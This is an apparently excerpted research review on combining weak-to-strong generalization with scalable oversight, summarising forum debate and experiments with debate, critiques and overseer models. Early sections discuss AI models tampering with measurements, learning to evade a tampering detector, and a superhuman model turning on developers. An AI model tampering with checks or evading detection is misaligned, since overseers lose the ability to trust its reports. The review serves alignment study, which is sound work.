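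In OpenAI's experiment, the overseer makes mistakes because it lacks ability. Here, the measurements would be sufficient without tampering, so a detector has to find only that one kind of error. Greenblatt describes two properties that could help: failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence, and measurements agree for a different reason when the outcome really occurred than when they were tampered with.

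Suppose three sensors in a warehouse all report that a delivery has arrived. In cases that people have verified, the sensors agree because the goods are there, but in a tampered case they agree because something altered the readings. A model trained to predict the readings may represent these two causes differently, and a detector could look for that difference inside the model. Greenblatt concedes that the properties are fuzzy. He and his colleagues had not found a definition precise enough to tell whether a given dataset has the right structure.

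If Greenblatt is right, weak-to-strong methods need special structure just as scalable oversight does, which brings the two approaches closer together.

The main objection in the comments concerns training. One commenter estimates that detecting bad behaviour in a finished system is less than 5% of the problem, and that the rest is making a system that doesn't behave badly. Once developers penalize whatever a detector flags, the detector becomes less reliable because it has become a target, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Another commenter adds that training would reward the model for avoiding detection as well as for avoiding tampering.

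A reply defends the idea with a concrete scheme in which human raters receive a report of the AI's actions and their consequences. Developers train on the ratings but lower the reward whenever the detector finds tampering with any part of this process. Because the raters can update their standards as they go, the detector only has to find tampering. The hope is that tampering remains clearly distinct inside the model, so that a fixed detector is enough. According to the reply, there will be borderline cases, but they should be tolerable if people have the resources to analyse many measurements.

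The first commenter answers that there is usually no sharp line between desired and undesired behaviour, and that training would discourage the model from developing one. Someone else suggests that a model rewarded for good behaviour early on might never try tampering. The response is that reinforcement learning has to explore creative strategies to be useful and will probably find tampering along the way. Much of the disagreement is about whether a detector keeps working after a model has trained against it, and nobody in the discussion had an experiment to settle that.

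## How was the post received, and what happened when researchers combined the approaches?

Radhakrishnan's post also appeared on LessWrong, a larger discussion site that carries posts from the AI Alignment Forum. The post went up on 16 December 2023, ten minutes after Leo Gao, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper, posted a link to the paper there. By June 2025, Radhakrishnan's post had 76 points and 4 comments, and Gao's link had 55 points and 5 comments.

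LessWrong users also vote on each year's posts about a year later. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, they wrote 6,264 posts in 2023, nominated 662 and ranked just over 200. Radhakrishnan's post is number 130 in a list that starts at 0, well outside the 50 that the site planned to feature. The post that proposed the adversarial test for scheming models ranked higher, at number 79. The only reviewer of Radhakrishnan's post calls the combined approach promising, but asks for someone to test it and compare it with each approach alone.

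The paper reached a much larger academic audience. Burns and colleagues gave a talk on it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and it became the usual reference for later work. By June 2025, the academic index AMiner listed 267 citations of the paper.

LessWrong points show how much one community liked a post or, for a link, how useful its members found the link, while citations show that researchers needed something from a source, even if only something to criticize. Users can vote for a post as soon as they have read it, and votes from long-standing users count for more. OpenAI's paper gave researchers a repeatable experiment, a metric and published code, whereas the post mostly gave advice, which people can follow without citing it. Later forum posts do link to the post, including a list of research areas in learning theory that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment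 Project published in August 2025.

### What OpenAI's team said about combining them

The idea of combining the approaches predates the post. Burns and colleagues had called them complementary, and they thank Greenblatt and Roger for feedback on drafts, so the two groups were in contact before either text appeared. An appendix to the paper outlines a plan in which developers align a model capable enough to do alignment research, then have it work out how to align much stronger systems. The techniques listed for the first step include both approaches.

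Leike goes further in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, which lists eight ways to combine the two approaches. In one, people judge a set of debates, and developers use a weak-to-strong technique to train their strongest model to extend those judgements to new debates. In another, developers split a task until the parts can't be divided further, then supervise those parts with a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods. This would help when a part is as hard as the original problem, which is where amplification is weakest.

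A third combination uses weak-to-strong generalization only as a check. Developers train a model with scalable oversight, then evaluate it with a reward model trained on human labels using a weak-to-strong technique. Leike likes this use because it avoids the "leap of faith" that worries him. He expects a superhuman model to recognize when developers are taking that leap, which would be a natural time for the model to turn on them. With a separate check, a dishonest model would have to stay consistent under two kinds of scrutiny.

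Leike also makes a rough estimate of what each part might contribute. His target is models with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level model. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and because evaluating is easier than generating, evaluation might cover another factor of 10 to 100. Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining factor of 10 to 100. The estimate assumes that the contributions multiply without overlapping, an assumption that experiments can test.

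A survey of AI alignment by Ji and colleagues credits Leike, not Radhakrishnan, for the combination. A footnote in Leike's essay refers readers to the paper's appendix and to "this post", which it doesn't name but which may be Radhakrishnan's. Radhakrishnan mainly added a way to judge combinations, by comparing them with baselines from both approaches and using common tests with and without scheming.

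### Background knowledge for a weak overseer

Within two months of the post, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, ran the comparison that the LessWrong reviewer later asked for. They used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and turned each item into a judgment of whether a proposed answer is correct. The overseer was a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with no training on the task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was its assistant, and a second copy of that model was the student.

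For each question, the assistant wrote a short piece of background knowledge. The overseer read it and labelled the proposed answer right or wrong. The researchers then finetuned the student on 5,000 of these labels and trained another student on labels the overseer produced without help. The test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| | No assistance | With background knowledge |
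| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer | 67.6% | 74.9% |
| Student trained on its labels | 82.6% | 84.8% |

Both approaches helped, and combining them worked best. Assistance alone added 7.3 percentage points, and training a student on unassisted labels added 15.0. The combination scored 84.8%, about 5 points below the 89.9% it would have reached if the two gains had not overlapped. The student trained on unassisted labels probably already avoided many of the errors that the background knowledge fixed. This is unsurprising, since the same model supplied the knowledge and learned from the labels.

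The comparison also shows that the student may improve much less than the labels it learns from. The overseer's accuracy rose 7.3 points and the student's 2.2. When Sang and colleagues ran the assisted labelling 11 times and combined the results, the overseer's accuracy rose another 1.9 points, to 76.8%, and the student's rose 0.3, to 85.1%. When they gave a student five labelled examples in its prompt instead of finetuning it, the assisted labels raised accuracy by just 0.2 points, or 0.7 when the prompt included each label's confidence.

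Debate lowered the overseer's accuracy. Two copies of the 7-billion-parameter model argued for and against each answer, and the overseer ruled after reading their final arguments. The overseer's accuracy was 64.2% after one round and 66.7% after three, both below the 67.6% it scored alone. The student trained on the labels from three rounds scored 82.2%.

In one example, the overseer had to judge whether "hydrogen" correctly answered a question about what organic chemistry studies. It rejected the answer when asked directly, but accepted it after reading a debate in which one side pointed out that hydrogen is abundant in living things. Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters, which had no training in following instructions, argued badly and that the transcripts were too long for such a small judge. They also suggest that debate may not suit questions with objective answers, but this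 is less convincing because debate is supposed to help a judge find out which of two answers is true.

The result comes from one dataset with small models, and the paper reports no error bars, so a 2.2-point difference could partly be luck. No student was trained on correct labels, so PGR can't be calculated. The weak-to-strong part is plain finetuning, without a confidence loss or a filter, so the result doesn't show how better oversight interacts with methods designed to improve generalization.

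### Debate with a trained overseer

Lang, Huang and Li, who wrote *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had more success with debate. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the overseer and a 14-billion-parameter one for both the debaters and the student. They credit Leike for the idea of combining the approaches and call their work the first demonstration of it, although Sang and colleagues had published one almost a year earlier.

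The main difference is that this overseer learned how to use debates:

1. Two copies of the large model argue for opposite answers to each question over three turns.
2. The researchers add the transcript to the question and finetune the small model on these longer examples with correct labels.
3. They repeat this to get four overseers, each trained on transcripts from a separate run of the debates.
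4. The four overseers label new examples, and the researchers average their predictions.
5. They finetune the large model on the averaged labels.

The overseers' access to correct labels is within Radhakrishnan's rule for models that stand in for people. The datasets were SciQ, the yes/no reading questions of BoolQ, the commonsense reading questions of CosmosQA, and AnthropicHH, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses. Test accuracy, in per cent, was:

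| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer trained without debate | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain finetuning | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, confidence loss | 91.4 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 49.5 |
| Student, one overseer trained with debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four overseers sharing a debate | 91.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 49.7 |
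| Student, four overseers with separate debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

The full method beat both plain finetuning and the confidence loss on every dataset. With the overseer trained without debate as the weak baseline, the full method raised performance gap recovered (PGR) over plain finetuning from 44% to 77% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ, and from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA.

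The rows in between make it harder to credit debate for this. A single overseer trained with debate improved on plain finetuning by 0.2 points on three datasets and not at all on the fourth. Most of the gain came from averaging four overseers with separate debates. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of arguments makes the group effective, and the comparison with four overseers sharing a debate supports this. But they did not average four overseers trained without debate, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gain depends on debate rather than on averaging varied overseers of any kind.

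Lang and colleagues also compared debate with two other scalable oversight methods. In consultancy, one copy of the large model argues for an answer chosen at random. In market-making, it argues against whichever answer the overseer currently favours. On SciQ, students scored 92.6% with the full debate method, 91.5% with consultancy and 91.6% with market-making. Debate's lead was much smaller with only one overseer, when students scored 91.7%. They acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

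We can learn almost nothing from the AnthropicHH result. The method's PGR there was 70%, but even the student trained on correct labels scored only 50.8%, about as well as guessing. This is unfortunate because both Radhakrishnan's critique hybrid and ordinary RLHF use preference data.

The gaps on the other datasets are only 2.3 to 3.9 points, since the student is twice the size of its overseer. The researchers avoided GPT-2 overseers because they considered them too weak for scalable oversight. They also found that accuracy fell when debates ran beyond three turns, which they attribute to the debaters losing track of long transcripts. They did not train a student on the debate-assisted labels with the confidence loss, so this experiment, too, tests better labels with plain finetuning.

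The table gives a rough ceiling for the earlier experiment. Its SciQ overseer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model much like the student that Sang and colleagues used, was trained on correct labels and scored 90.0%. Using that score as the ceiling and the unaided overseer's score as the baseline, their student's PGR would be about 0.67 with unassisted labels and 0.77 with background knowledge. These figures are approximate because the training data differed.

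### Other ways to use the stronger model

Li and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to preferences in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For each example, the strong model produces a small decision tree of principles and relevant knowledge. An already aligned weak model then picks the informative parts of the tree and makes the final annotation. They report that the method works on six preference datasets, which are closer than SciQ to the problem of training reward models.

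*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reverses the usual roles in critique by having a weak model comment on a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revises. The weak model only has to point to a useful revision without misleading the strong model. It doesn't have to solve the task or judge the answer. The researchers then filter the critiques for quality and train the strong model to behave as it did when given the good ones. During training, performance improved on an instruction-following test and on graduate-level science questions.

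Giving the student critiques instead of labels changes the kind of supervision more than it strengthens the supervisor, so it doesn't exactly fit either of Radhakrishnan's hybrids. It may avoid one of their problems, which is that the student is given labels to imitate even when they are wrong, because a student can in principle ignore a bad critique. The experiments suggest that this protection is limited, since whether critiques helped reliably depended heavily on their quality.

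### Better judges and a wider gap

Debate failed in Sang and colleagues' experiment and helped only a little in Lang and colleagues', but the judges and debaters in both were weak by current standards. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested much more capable ones in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their experiment covers only scalable oversight, because they trained no model and measured only how accurately a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers.

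A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. This is a stronger baseline than Lang and colleagues used, because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it considers wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers that a program can check.

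The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. Debate helped in three of five pairings:

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater's solo accuracy | Judge's solo accuracy | Gain from debate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
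| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain fell to 7.3 points but was still statistically significant. The small effects in the second and third rows were not significant.

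Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims for itself. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate failed. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the cases where it reached a correct verdict. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge tended to summarize the disagreement instead of investigating it. The overseer that accepted hydrogen after a debate may have made a similar mistake. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

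Where debate worked, the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This favours the arrangement in Radhakrishnan's first hybrid, in which the overseer reads critiques without a long debate.

The results also weaken Radhakrishnan's practical reason for studying the two approaches separately, which was that an overseer far weaker than the student could not take part in scalable oversight. Gemini 3 Flash used the critic's help well, even though it solved only an eighth of the logic puzzles by itself and its debater solved five-eighths. Debate failed in pairings where the judge and debater were much closer in ability, so a wide gap did not cause those failures. However, an overseer still needs some basic competence, and solo accuracy on puzzles is a different measure from the gap in training compute that OpenAI studied.

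Elasky and colleagues caution that better labels don't guarantee a better model after training. The SciQ results support this caution, since less than a third of the overseer's improvement reached the student. The kind of error matters too. In the three successful pairings, debate made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve wrong solutions, and training on those mistaken approvals would teach a model to produce convincing but faulty work. A student might avoid some of these errors without debate, and measuring that would require training a student on each set of labels.
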